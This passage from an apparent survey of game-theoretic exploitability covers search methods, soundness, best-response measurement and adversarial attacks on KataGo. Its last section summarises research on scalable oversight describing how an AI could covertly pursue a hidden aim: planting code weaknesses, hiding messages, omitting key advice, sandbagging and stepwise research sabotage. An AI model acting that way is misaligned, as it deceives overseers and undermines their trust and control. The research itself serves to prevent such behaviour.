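For each public situation, one network produces a limited number of abstract information sets, and another assigns each real information set to one of them. LAMIR groups information sets with similar properties, such as the same legal moves or similar action probabilities under a policy trained with R-NaD. A third network predicts how play moves from one abstract situation to the next. During a match, LAMIR builds a small tree from these predictions, solves it with CFR⁺, and plays the strategy for the abstract information set that matches its real one. At the search limit,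 both players choose among variations of the trained policy, derived from the directions in which that policy changed during training.

Kubíček and Lisý measured exact exploitability in five-card Goofspiel and a small version of Oshi-Zumo, another game of secret bids. With enough abstract information sets, LAMIR was less exploitable than R-NaD trained on the same number of games. LAMIR was still somewhat exploitable even when it could represent every real information set, mainly because it predicted rewards imperfectly.

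In larger versions of Goofspiel, the comparison was limited to win rates. Against R-NaD, LAMIR with its better grouping method won 62 percent of games with 10 cards, 61 percent with 13 and 80 percent with 15. The 2023 search method won only 52 percent with 13 cards, probably because most subgames were too large for it to solve.

Merging information sets can break the perfect recall that CFR's usual convergence proof requires. CFR still converges under a weaker condition, which LAMIR's versions of Goofspiel and Oshi-Zumo meet, but many other games, including Battleship, Fog of War chess and Stratego, do not. Even when the condition holds, CFR converges to an equilibrium of the learned game, which may be exploitable in the real one. LAMIR also does not model chance events, so it is not suited to poker.

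### Ataraxos

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, which plays Stratego without building a public belief state or solving a subgame. Self-play trains one network to arrange its 40 pieces and another to move them. A penalty for departing from a simple random policy keeps play varied. Training starts with a strong penalty and large updates, then gradually reduces both. Reducing the penalty too quickly produced fast early progress, but the policy then lost its randomness, stopped improving and was often easy to exploit.

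After training, Ataraxos uses more self-play games to train a belief network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces one at a time. To choose a move in a match, it proceeds as follows:

1. It samples possible arrangements of the hidden pieces from the belief network.
2. It tries each candidate move and continues the game for up to 40 moves, with the move network playing both sides.
3. It averages the network's value estimates for the positions it reaches.
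4. It makes one update to its policy for the current decision, using magnetic mirror descent, and draws a move from the result.

The value estimates assume that the opponent plays like Ataraxos. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a search with this assumption would find that all moves are worth 0 at equilibrium. But magnetic mirror descent penalises changes to the existing policy, so the search would not switch to an arbitrary move. With the penalty weights used in the Stratego matches and a uniform reference policy, it would raise the probability of Scissors from 0.20 to only 0.21, giving an exploitability of about 0.03. Errors in the estimates matter more, because with the same weights, overestimating a move's value by 0.05 would multiply its odds by almost ten.

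In Stratego, search with a penalty for departing from the move network raised Ataraxos's Elo rating from 2095 to 2218, but search without the penalty lowered it to 1733. Sokota and colleagues explain that, without the penalty, the search exploited patterns in its own network's play that other opponents do not share.

The policies and value estimates took a week to train on 16 H100 GPUs, and the belief network took four days on four GPUs. The total cost was less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash, the earlier Stratego program trained with R-NaD, cost $3 million to $4.5 million. They also dispute that DeepNash had reached the level of top human players, because most strong players had left the website where it was tested. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

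Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. They played the 20 games over three weeks, and he knew the program would not adapt to him, so he had time to look for weaknesses. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship. These results are evidence of robustness against people, but they do not bound exploitability. The convergence proof for magnetic mirror descent does not cover trained networks or a search based on their estimates.

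In Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, the policy without search beat Niemeijer 26 to 21, with 3 draws. With search, Ataraxos won a second series against him 31 to 14, with 5 draws, although he had already played 50 games against a similar policy.

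## When a search algorithm has no fixed strategy

Exploitability is defined for a fixed strategy, which gives one set of action probabilities for each information set. A program that searches during play computes these probabilities only when it needs them, and they may depend on random sampling, the time available, or earlier matches. Researchers used to evaluate such a program by running its search at every information set, combining the results into one strategy, and computing that strategy's exploitability. Šustr, Schmid and colleagues (2020), in *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games*, call this method tabularisation and show that its results can be badly wrong.

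Schmid illustrates the difficulty with a program that repeatedly plays Rock, Paper, Scissors in that order. It uses each action a third of the time, and choosing each action at random with probability one third has zero exploitability. But an opponent who knows the program's order wins every round.

### Coordinated Matching Pennies and PlayCache

Šustr and colleagues base their argument on a game called Coordinated Matching Pennies. The first player secretly chooses Heads or Tails. A public random event with two equally likely outcomes then puts the second player in information set s₁ or s₂, where he also chooses Heads or Tails. The first player wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ.

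Let p and q be the probabilities that he chooses Heads in s₁ and in s₂. She has to choose before the random event, so she faces Heads with probability (p + q)/2. Always choosing Heads earns her p + q − 1 on average, and always choosing Tails earns her the opposite. The value of the game is 0, and his exploitability is

expl(p, q) = |p + q − 1|

Every pair with p + q = 1 is therefore optimal. For example, he can toss a fair coin in both information sets (p = q = 1/2), or always choose Heads in s₁ and Tails in s₂ (p = 1, q = 0).

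PlayCache is a program for the second player. It chooses Heads in the first information set it ever reaches and Tails in the other, and it stores each choice and repeats it on every return. Querying it in s₁ and then s₂ gives the strategy (1, 0), while the reverse order gives (0, 1). Both strategies have zero exploitability.

However, PlayCache always chooses Heads in its first match, whichever information set it is in, so an opponent who also chooses Heads is certain to win that match. From the second match on, PlayCache is committed to (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the opponent can't expect to win anything more. No fixed strategy would produce this change after the first match.

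### Soundness

Šustr and colleagues therefore measure an algorithm over a series of matches. An algorithm is (k, ε)-sound if, over every series of k or more matches, its expected average payoff against every opponent is at least what a fixed ε-equilibrium strategy would earn. The opponent may know the algorithm and remember earlier matches. If the condition holds from the first match, the algorithm is ε-sound. This guarantees an expected average payoff of at least u* − ε, where u* is the value of the game. PlayCache loses at most 1 in total, or 1/k per match over k matches, so it is 1-sound and (100, 0.01)-sound.

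The test for soundness uses a response game, which joins k matches and replaces the algorithm's decisions with chance moves that have the same probabilities. The opponent is then the only player, and her best result is the most that anyone can win from the algorithm in k matches. This is rarely feasible to calculate, because the algorithm may act differently after every possible history. A single match of Coordinated Matching Pennies can play out in eight ways, so ten matches can play out in about a billion. The test also checks only the worst case, while the definition, read literally, also requires the algorithm to do as well as an equilibrium strategy against weak opponents.

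Regret gives a simpler proof for some algorithms. The best fixed strategy in hindsight averages at least u* per match, so an algorithm with regret of at most R after k matches averages at least u* − R/k. Šustr and colleagues state a shortfall of at most R/(2k), which is not correct in general. For example, if one action always pays 1 and another always pays 0, choosing the worse action in the first match gives a regret of 1 and a payoff 1 below u*.

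### Three levels of consistency

Another way to prove soundness is to show that an algorithm plays like some equilibrium strategy. Šustr and colleagues distinguish three levels, depending on how much of the algorithm's play a single strategy has to match.

| Level | Requirement | Guarantee when information is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Local consistency | For each decision, some ε-equilibrium strategy has the same probabilities there | None |
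| Global consistency | For each series of matches, one ε-equilibrium strategy matches every decision in it | The average payoff approaches at least u* − ε |
| Strong global consistency | One ε-equilibrium strategy, chosen in advance, matches every decision in every series | The average payoff is at least u* − ε from the first match |

Local consistency is too weak a requirement. Suppose a search finds the equilibrium strategy (1, 0) when it is in s₁ and (1/2, 1/2) when it is in s₂. It uses only the probability for its current state, so its actual strategy is (1, 1/2). It therefore chooses Heads three quarters of the time, and an opponent who always chooses Heads wins 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5 per match on average. Every strategy in this game is locally consistent, because any p is optimal together with q = 1 − p. This includes always choosing Heads, which has an exploitability of 1.

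A program can make this mistake even with a solver that provably finds equilibria. Schmid describes a program that runs such a solver a little longer before each move and then acts on the latest solution. If the solver switches to a different equilibrium between moves, the program's moves may not combine into an equilibrium strategy.

A program can safely change equilibrium between matches, but it is risky to let the choice of equilibrium depend on what happens during a match. For example, a program that plays (1, 0) in odd-numbered matches and (0, 1) in even-numbered ones is sound, because it follows a complete equilibrium strategy in each match. It is not globally consistent, since no single strategy matches its play in s₁ in both kinds of match. An algorithm can therefore be sound without meeting either of the stronger conditions.

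PlayCache is globally consistent, because either (1, 0) or (0, 1) matches everything it ever does. Which of them it turns out to be depends on the first match, and that is why it can lose at the start. For any globally consistent algorithm, Šustr and colleagues prove that

expected average payoff over k matches ≥ u* − ε − |S₁|Δ/k

where |S₁| is the number of information sets in which the algorithm acts and Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. The proof relies on the fact that a globally consistent algorithm must repeat its probabilities whenever it returns to an information set. At the start of each match, some ε-equilibrium strategy agrees with it everywhere it has already been. The algorithm can do worse than that strategy only if the match reaches a new information set, and then by at most Δ. Each such match uses up at least one new information set, so there are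 at most |S₁| of them.

For PlayCache, |S₁| and Δ are both 2, so the bound allows a total loss of 4, while the actual loss is 1. In limit hold'em, each player has more than 10¹⁴ information sets, so the bound is too large to be useful for a match of realistic length. Šustr and colleagues knew of no algorithm other than PlayCache that is globally consistent but not strongly globally consistent.

A strongly globally consistent algorithm in effect follows one strategy from the beginning, so tabularisation gives the right answer. One way to prove strong global consistency is to show that the algorithm is globally consistent and that its decisions never depend on earlier matches. If a series of matches visits every information set, global consistency means that some ε-equilibrium strategy agrees with all the algorithm's decisions in that series. Since the algorithm always makes the same decision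 at each information set, the same strategy agrees with its decisions in every other series.

### Why perfect information is easier

When players can see everything, local consistency can be enough. A chess position has a single value, which doesn't depend on how either player would have acted elsewhere. A program that always picks a move preserving this value will keep it until the end of the game, even if it takes each move from a different equilibrium.

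The equilibria must be subgame perfect, meaning they are optimal in every position, including those they never reach. Suppose a player can stop and collect 1, or continue and then choose between 1 and 0. Continuing and taking 1 is optimal. Stopping is also optimal, even if the strategy would take 0 after continuing, because it never faces that choice. A search that takes its first move from the first strategy and its second move from the other continues and then collects 0.

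Subgame perfection does not help in Coordinated Matching Pennies. Schmid points out that s₁ and s₂ are each the second player's first decision, and nothing before them could coordinate the two. What the second player should do in s₁ depends on what he would have done in s₂, which the match can no longer reach.

### Online Outcome Sampling

*Online Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization for Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Lisý, Lanctot and Bowling, 2015) introduced Online Outcome Sampling (OOS), which runs Monte Carlo CFR during a match. Before each decision, OOS simulates many games from the beginning and steers a fixed share of them towards the current situation. It leaves the rest unsteered because the best strategy in the current situation can depend on events elsewhere in the game, as it depends on the selling prices in Coin Toss.

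Lisý and colleagues proved that, with enough time, the search produces an ε-equilibrium with high probability, and they therefore called OOS consistent. The theorem covers only the complete strategy from a single search. During play, OOS runs a differently steered search in each situation and uses only part of each result, so it is only locally consistent. *Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Kovařík and Lisý, 2018) described OOS as theoretically sound, but Lanctot and Bowling, two of its designers, were among those who pointed out this problem in 2020.

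To demonstrate this, Šustr and colleagues imitated OOS in Coordinated Matching Pennies. They ran one set of searches steered towards s₁ and another towards s₂, and averaged the results over 30,000 random seeds. They set the initial regrets to favour (1/2, 1/2) in the searches for s₁ and (1, 0) in those for s₂. After a million iterations, each search had an exploitability of about 0.001 on its own. Combining p from the first set with q from the second gave a strategy with an exploitability of 0.17. If the searches had stayed at the equilibria their initial regrets favoured, the combination would have been (1/2, 0), with an exploitability of 0.5.

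They repeated the test in Kuhn poker, where the first player's search aimed for a different equilibrium with each card. The combined strategy was again more exploitable than the worst single search. If each search had reached its equilibrium exactly, the first player would always bet the King, never bet the Jack, and call with the Queen half the time. This strategy has an exploitability of 1/9.

Because the searches were deliberately given different starting points, the experiments show that OOS can fail badly but not how badly it would fail without them. Šustr and colleagues defend the set-up by noting that the initial regrets were small enough to build up in fewer than 500 samples. More search time does not reliably fix the problem, because it brings each search closer to an equilibrium but not necessarily to the same one. The searches would eventually agree if the program had only one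 equilibrium strategy to find.

### Why re-solving passes

Safe re-solving prevents this mismatch by limiting what the opponent can earn in each situation. Suppose a program plays second in Coordinated Matching Pennies, has an optimal blueprint (p, q), and re-solves in s₁. Against the blueprint, the opponent earns 2p − 1 there if she chose Heads and 1 − 2p if she chose Tails. The new probability p′ must not raise either payoff:

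2p′ − 1 ≤ 2p − 1 and 1 − 2p′ ≤ 1 − 2p

Only p′ = p meets both conditions. By the same argument, the program must keep q in s₂. The program can therefore run the two searches separately, and their results will still be compatible. Unsafe solving imposes no such conditions and is not even locally consistent, since it may return a strategy that is not part of any equilibrium.

DeepStack takes the opponent's payoffs from its previous search, so all its decisions in a match trace back to one solution at the start. Šustr and colleagues classify DeepStack, Libratus and ReBeL as strongly globally consistent. This applies to the idealised algorithms, without the shortcuts the programs used in real matches.

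In practice each search is approximate. Šustr, Kovařík and Lisý extended continual re-solving from poker to other games and proved a bound on its exploitability. As in DeepStack's bound, the errors of successive searches add up. Their program also handles games in which a player may move several times before anything public happens. It searches once and uses the stored strategy for all those moves, instead of searching again and possibly finding a different solution.

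Schmid used tabularisation to measure the exploitability of continual re-solving in Leduc poker and a pursuit game. This is valid because the search's answers do not depend on earlier matches. Exploitability fell as each search ran longer. When the search used approximate values at its depth limit, exploitability stopped falling at a level that depended on how accurate those values were.

### Measuring a search that uses random numbers

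A search that samples at random gives a different answer each time, even if it keeps no memory between matches. Šustr, Kovařík and Lisý describe two ways to measure its exploitability. The first computes the exploitability of the combined strategy from each run and averages the results, which assumes that the opponent knows the program's random numbers. The second, which they consider more realistic, averages the strategies first and then computes the exploitability of that average strategy.

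The exploitability of a program's average strategy can be much lower than the average exploitability of the strategies it chooses from. For example, a program in Coordinated Matching Pennies might toss a coin to choose between (1, 1) and (0, 0). Each of these has an exploitability of 1, but their average, (1/2, 1/2), has an exploitability of 0. The lower figure is correct if the program tosses the coin again before every match. If it tosses only once and keeps the same strategy, an opponent can work out that strategy from the first match and win all the others.

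Tabularisation is still used to measure exploitability in small games. Kubicek and colleagues, whose 2026 method continues to train a neural policy during play, merged the results of all their searches into one strategy. They worked through each game from the beginning, starting every search from the network produced at the preceding decision. Re-solving improved weak blueprints, but in Goofspiel and Leduc it made the strongest ones slightly more exploitable. They suggest that errors from early searches accumulated in later ones, and that noise from sampling and value estimates also contributed.

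In large games, they restored the original network after every match, because training for one situation also changed how the network played in others. The reset also prevents an opponent from gaining an advantage by steering what the program learns in earlier matches.

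## Measuring exploitability when the best response is out of reach

An exact best response requires a pass over the whole game tree, which is impossible in no-limit hold'em or Go. Researchers instead build an opponent, let it play against the program, and record how much it wins. This can show that a program is exploitable, but not that it is safe.

### Lower and upper bounds

A best response is the most damaging opponent that a strategy x can face, so every opponent strategy y satisfies

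v − xᵀAy ≤ expl(x)

If the players swap seats after each game, the values of the two seats cancel, and the left side becomes the opponent's average winnings. Any opponent's average winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling noise. If an opponent wins nothing, the test is uninformative, because exploitability is at least zero for any policy. For example, opponents who always play Rock or always play Scissors win nothing on average against the rock-paper-scissors player who chooses Rock half the time. A test with only these two opponents would miss that the player can be exploited by always playing Paper.

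An upper bound on exploitability must hold against every possible opponent. An exact best response gives such a bound because no opponent can do better. Regret also gives one, since it determines the NashConv of the players' average strategies. But a regret bound applies only to the game the solver ran on, which may be a simplified version of the real one.

### An exact best response in limit hold'em

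Two-player limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ game states. A computer that examined three billion of them a second would need about ten years for one pass. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, reduced this to 76 processor-days, or just over a day on 72 processors, with four changes:

- Their program walks through the tree of public events and handles all of a player's possible hands together. The opponent cannot see which of up to 1,326 hands she holds, so the program looks up his action probabilities once instead of once for each hand. They estimate that this alone made the computation 110 times faster.
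- At the end of a hand, the program sorts the possible holdings by strength. It can then keep running totals of the probability that the opponent's hand is weaker, equal or stronger, instead of comparing every pair of hands. A small correction removes pairs of hands that share a card. This step became 7.7 times faster.
- The program merges deals that differ only in how the suits are labelled, which makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller.
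- It splits the game after the first betting round into 24,570 parts that separate processors can solve.

The result is still exact. Johanson and colleagues used the method to measure the exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, including Rockhopper, which had won the elimination event. Figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
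|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (elimination entry) | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean (total-winnings entry) | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

A player who always folds loses 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and a strong professional aims to win about 50. Match results gave little idea of how exploitable the programs were. PULPO was almost three times as exploitable as Hyperborean, but it lost to Rockhopper by only slightly more than Hyperborean did, and it won the event that ranked programs by total winnings.

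The exact figures also showed overfitting. Most of these programs came from running CFR on a simplified game that grouped similar hands. As CFR ran longer, exploitability kept falling in the simplified game, but in the real game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. Larger simplified games consistently produced less exploitable strategies, which researchers had doubted because of counterexamples in toy poker. For reasons that remain unclear, a strategy trained in a game that paid winners a 7 percent bonus had an exploitability of 227 in the real game, compared with 235 for a strategy trained with the correct payoffs. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the bonus may hide some of the errors caused by grouping hands.

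### Local best response in no-limit hold'em

No-limit hold'em is far too large for this method. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a cheap substitute, local best response (LBR), which plays against a program whose strategy it can query. It chooses each action as follows:

1. It keeps a probability for every hand the program may hold. After each of the program's actions, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the program's real strategy.
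2. For each bet it considers, it computes how often the program would fold and which hands the program would continue with.
3. It computes its own chance of winning if nobody bets again.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected payoff, or folds if no action has a positive one.

Suppose the pot is P, there is no bet to call, and LBR considers betting a. If the program folds with probability f, and LBR beats the remaining hands with probability w, the bet is worth

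fP + (1 − f)[w(P + a) − (1 − w)a]

Suppose LBR holds a hand that wins 20 percent of the time and the pot is 10. Checking is worth 2. If a bet of 10 makes the program fold 70 percent of its hands, and LBR always loses to the other 30 percent, betting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so LBR bluffs.

LBR looks only one action ahead, and its assumption about later betting is usually false. Its winnings are still a lower bound on the program's exploitability because it follows the rules of poker and has no access to the program's cards. Lisý and Bowling tested several competition programs, along with a program that doesn't group hands but considers only pot-sized and all-in bets. The table gives LBR's winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. In the rows marked "last two rounds", LBR only checked or called before the third betting round.

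| Actions available to LBR | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | Program without hand grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold and call, all rounds | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Also pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

Slumbot and Act1 finished second and third in the 2016 competition, where the top three programs were separated by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand in their matches. Against a best response, both would lose less than a quarter as much by folding every hand as by playing their own strategies.

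The table also shows how much a lower bound depends on the opponent. LBR won almost five times as much from Slumbot when it had to wait until the third round, because otherwise it made large bets before it had learned enough about Slumbot's hand. The program without hand grouping can be exploited, although it appears safe in the first two rows. When Lisý and Bowling restricted both sides to the bets that this program considers, an exact best response won 90, while LBR lost 536. This is a reason for caution about DeepStack, which beat the same kind of attack.

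Schmid attributes the losses of the competition programs to the way they translate unfamiliar bets into familiar ones. Going by Lisý and Bowling's figures, grouping hands seems to have been the larger problem. Against Hyperborean 2014, LBR won 4,789 using only bets that Hyperborean had prepared for, so Hyperborean had nothing to translate. For the program without hand grouping, translation was clearly the main weakness.

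### ISMCTS-BR

*OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for no-limit poker programs, supplements LBR with an opponent trained by reinforcement learning. LBR assumes that betting will stop, which makes sense only in poker. Timbers and colleagues developed ISMCTS-BR for other games too. It adapts the combination of a neural network and tree search from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing itself.

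The agent under test stays frozen, so finding a best response becomes a single-player problem. For each decision, the exploiter does the following:

1. It uses the agent's policy and Bayes' rule to compute the exact probability of every position it may be in, and draws one.
2. It simulates play from there. On its own turns, it favours moves that have done well so far or that its network recommends, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. On the agent's turns, it draws a move from the agent's policy.
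3. When the simulation reaches a position outside the search tree, the network estimates the exploiter's payoff. If the game ends first, the exploiter uses the real payoff.
4. It adds the result to the averages for the information sets it passed through, and starts again with a new draw.
5. After a fixed number of simulations, it chooses a move according to how often it tried each one.

The network then learns to predict the results of finished games and the moves the search preferred. The search must draw positions with the correct probabilities. Earlier versions did not, and would not have found an exact best response even with unlimited time. Storing averages by information set also prevents the exploiter from using cards it cannot see.

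ISMCTS-BR usually came close to the exact answer where Timbers and colleagues knew it. Against CFR⁺ strategies stopped after ten rounds, it found 95 to 99.9 percent of NashConv in small versions of Goofspiel and Scotland Yard. Against a player who acts at random, it found 98 percent in Leduc poker and 90 percent in limit hold'em, where LBR found only about 65 percent. But the method is slow. Timbers and colleagues report in an earlier version of the paper that ISMCTS-BR took 150 seconds in Leduc, while an exact best response took 30 microseconds.

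In no-limit hold'em it won 1.259 big blinds per hand against a reconstruction of Slumbot. That is more than LBR won when allowed to bet in every round, but less than a third of what LBR won when Lisý and Bowling restricted it to betting only in later rounds. A general method can therefore miss most of a weakness that a method using a little poker knowledge finds.

The exploiter failed more clearly in chess. In the earlier version of the paper, it beat an AlphaZero-style agent taken from early in training but not one taken from later. The later agent was not especially strong, since it lost to the chess program Stockfish at levels above 5. Timbers and colleagues think the exploiter never won a game by chance and so had nothing to learn from.

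In Go, Timbers and colleagues tested two AlphaZero-style agents that had learned to evaluate positions in different ways. Each used 800 search simulations per move. ISMCTS-BR won roughly 20 percent of games against the first agent and 40 percent against the second, and Timbers and colleagues concluded that the first was less exploitable. But if a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and the players alternate colours, a win rate below half gives a negative lower bound, which is uninformative because exploitability cannot be negative. The second agent had won about 77 percent of its games against the first, so an ordinary match gave a better lower bound on the first agent's exploitability, 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54. In any case, two lower bounds cannot determine which agent is more exploitable.

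The results improved when the exploiter trained first against an agent using one simulation per move, and the number was then raised to 10, 50 and eventually 800. Timbers and colleagues report a win rate of around 90 percent with this method. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) interpret the same results as a win rate of 90 percent against an agent without search and 65 percent against one using 800 simulations.

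### Adversaries that beat KataGo

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to control more of the board. A connected group of stones is captured when the opponent occupies every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chances of winning, then improves both by search. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

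Wang and colleagues trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo. Each adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's parameters. During search, the adversary sampled KataGo's replies from that network. It learned only from its own moves so that it would not simply imitate KataGo. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones with more search.

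Their first adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It staked out a small territory and left a few stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. People would treat those stones as dead, but under the computer rules KataGo had to capture them before the area counted. KataGo passed before doing so, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with KataGo behind. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a rule about when KataGo may pass, and the adversary then lost 1,000 games out of 1,000. Timbers and colleagues' exploiter had already found a similar weakness in scoring.

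Repeating the training against the protected version produced a more serious attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then gradually surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its winning chances at over 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the threat only one move before the capture. Training this adversary took 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

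| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

The first row implies an exploitability of at least about 0.95, out of a maximum of 1, if the players take each colour equally often. More search helps KataGo, but it still lost most of the games at ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

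The adversary loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by being stronger. The attack also works without special access to the target program. The unchanged adversary won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo account on a public server. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start.

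### Attempts to remove the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its training games in positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, except against versions with very little search. After further training, however, the adversary won 47 percent of games against a network from May 2023 at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. In one, they alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

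| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
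| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Same separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Unlike the ring, the "gift" attack relies on a rule against repeating earlier board positions. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could capture one in return, but the rule forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives the forbidden moves as an input.

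Nine rounds of attack and defence did help. The final program beat every earlier adversary in the series, and the separately trained adversary almost stopped winning once the program searched 4,096 positions per move. But that adversary used less than 5 percent of the computing power spent on the defended program. The attacks differ in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People find them all about equally easy to defend against, but training the networks against one version did not protect them against the next.

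These results suggest that defending against a known attack takes much less computing power than finding a new one. In the alternating experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program robust, if researchers could generate varied attacks with less computing power.

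### Go programs in 2026

KataGo has since moved to transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports significantly stronger play and fewer mistakes in complicated fights for the same amount of search. Better average play does not show that the ring attack has stopped working, and Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives no reason to expect a transformer to prevent it. However, their transformer was much weaker than the best KataGo networks, and they leave open whether a much deeper one would do better.

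In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026) reports that he had a two-stone head start, which gave him an estimated 99 percent chance of winning when the deciding game began. KataGo had 20 seconds per move, and he had five hours in total. He avoided fights, protected his territory and won that game by 11.5 points. The result does not give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability in an even game, because the head start changes the value of the game.

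### Why self-play left the weakness in place

Some idealised forms of self-play, such as fictitious play, converge to equilibrium. KataGo, however, trains against its own current policy, which has the same weaknesses. If neither side can attack a ring of stones effectively, misjudging one doesn't lose games, so training provides no signal to correct the mistake. Self-play tends to remove weaknesses that are easy to stumble upon, so those that remain may be hard to find by chance but easy to exploit once found.

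KataGo's developer had suggested another cause, that convolutional networks learn to rely on local patterns to judge whether a group is safe, and these patterns fail for large rings. The transformer's losses are evidence against this. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likely remaining cause, but they did not train a comparable program without it. A reader's comment on *Beyond the Board*, their summary of the study, suggests instead that the attacks delay the collapse until it is too many moves away for the network to detect. This would fit the finding that more search helps.

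Both Go studies suggest trying methods designed to approach equilibrium, such as PSRO or R-NaD. Neither did better than well-tuned policy gradients in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison, but the five games they tested are too small to show whether the same would be true in Go.

### Is worst-case loss the right goal?

In the earlier version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues argue that exact exploitability would not be useful in large games of perfect information, even if someone could compute it, because a single beatable line of play can make a strong program as exploitable as one that always resigns. Every practical Go program probably has such a line, so nearly all of them would get the worst possible score. The measure is more informative in poker, where strategies are randomised and losses vary in size.

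"Approximate Exploitability: Learning a Best Response in Large Games" proposes measuring how hard an agent is to exploit as well as how much it can lose. In Leduc poker, always folding has an exploitability of 1, and a CFR⁺ strategy stopped after seven iterations has an exploitability of 1.01. ISMCTS-BR, the paper's method for learning a best response, needed more training to exploit the CFR⁺ strategy than to exploit always folding, as one would expect if the CFR⁺ strategy is the better player.

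Tseng and colleagues also don't require perfect play. They ask whether an opponent can make the program commit game-losing blunders that a person would not, how much computing power training a successful adversary takes, and whether the program can overcome its weaknesses by searching longer. KataGo does badly on the first test, because a person who knows about the ring attack can easily avoid it. An adversary trained with 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, or a person who has studied some game records, is a far more realistic threat than a perfect opponent.

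However, the effort needed to attack a program is harder to determine than its exploitability, because that effort depends on the attacker's methods. The least effort any known attack has required is only an upper bound on the minimum, and a better training method or a published game record can lower that bound without any change to the program.

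## A zero-sum game to stop an AI from misusing free choices

Pfau and Irving choose the payoffs of their game, whereas those of poker and Go are given. They do this to stop an AI from pursuing an aim of its own when it chooses among equally rewarded answers.

### The exploitable search problem

Pfau and Irving work on scalable oversight, which means rewarding an AI correctly on tasks that people cannot easily judge. In low-stakes settings, where no single failure is catastrophic, they hope to guarantee that the AI is wrong in only a small fraction of cases. The research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), *UK AISI's Alignment Team* (2025), notes that learning theory treats these failures as random, while a capable AI might choose which cases to get wrong.

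*Unexploitable search* describes how an AI could serve a hidden aim across many queries without making errors that lower its reward. It could leave weaknesses in working code, or hide messages there for later misuse. Pfau and Irving also imagine an AI that gives sound advice about which experiments to run but never mentions what the researchers have overlooked.

A commenter on the post disputes the last example, arguing that a judge who compared two pieces of advice would prefer the one that mentioned the oversight. The deceptive AI would then lose reward, so the commenter considers this sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The commenter's clearer example is an answer that does well on everything anyone can check but also contains a very subtle weakness. Pfau replied that research sabotage differs from ordinary sandbagging when a harmful answer is easy to produce but its flaw is hard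 to explain to a person, and when each step looks harmless but several steps together prepare an attack.

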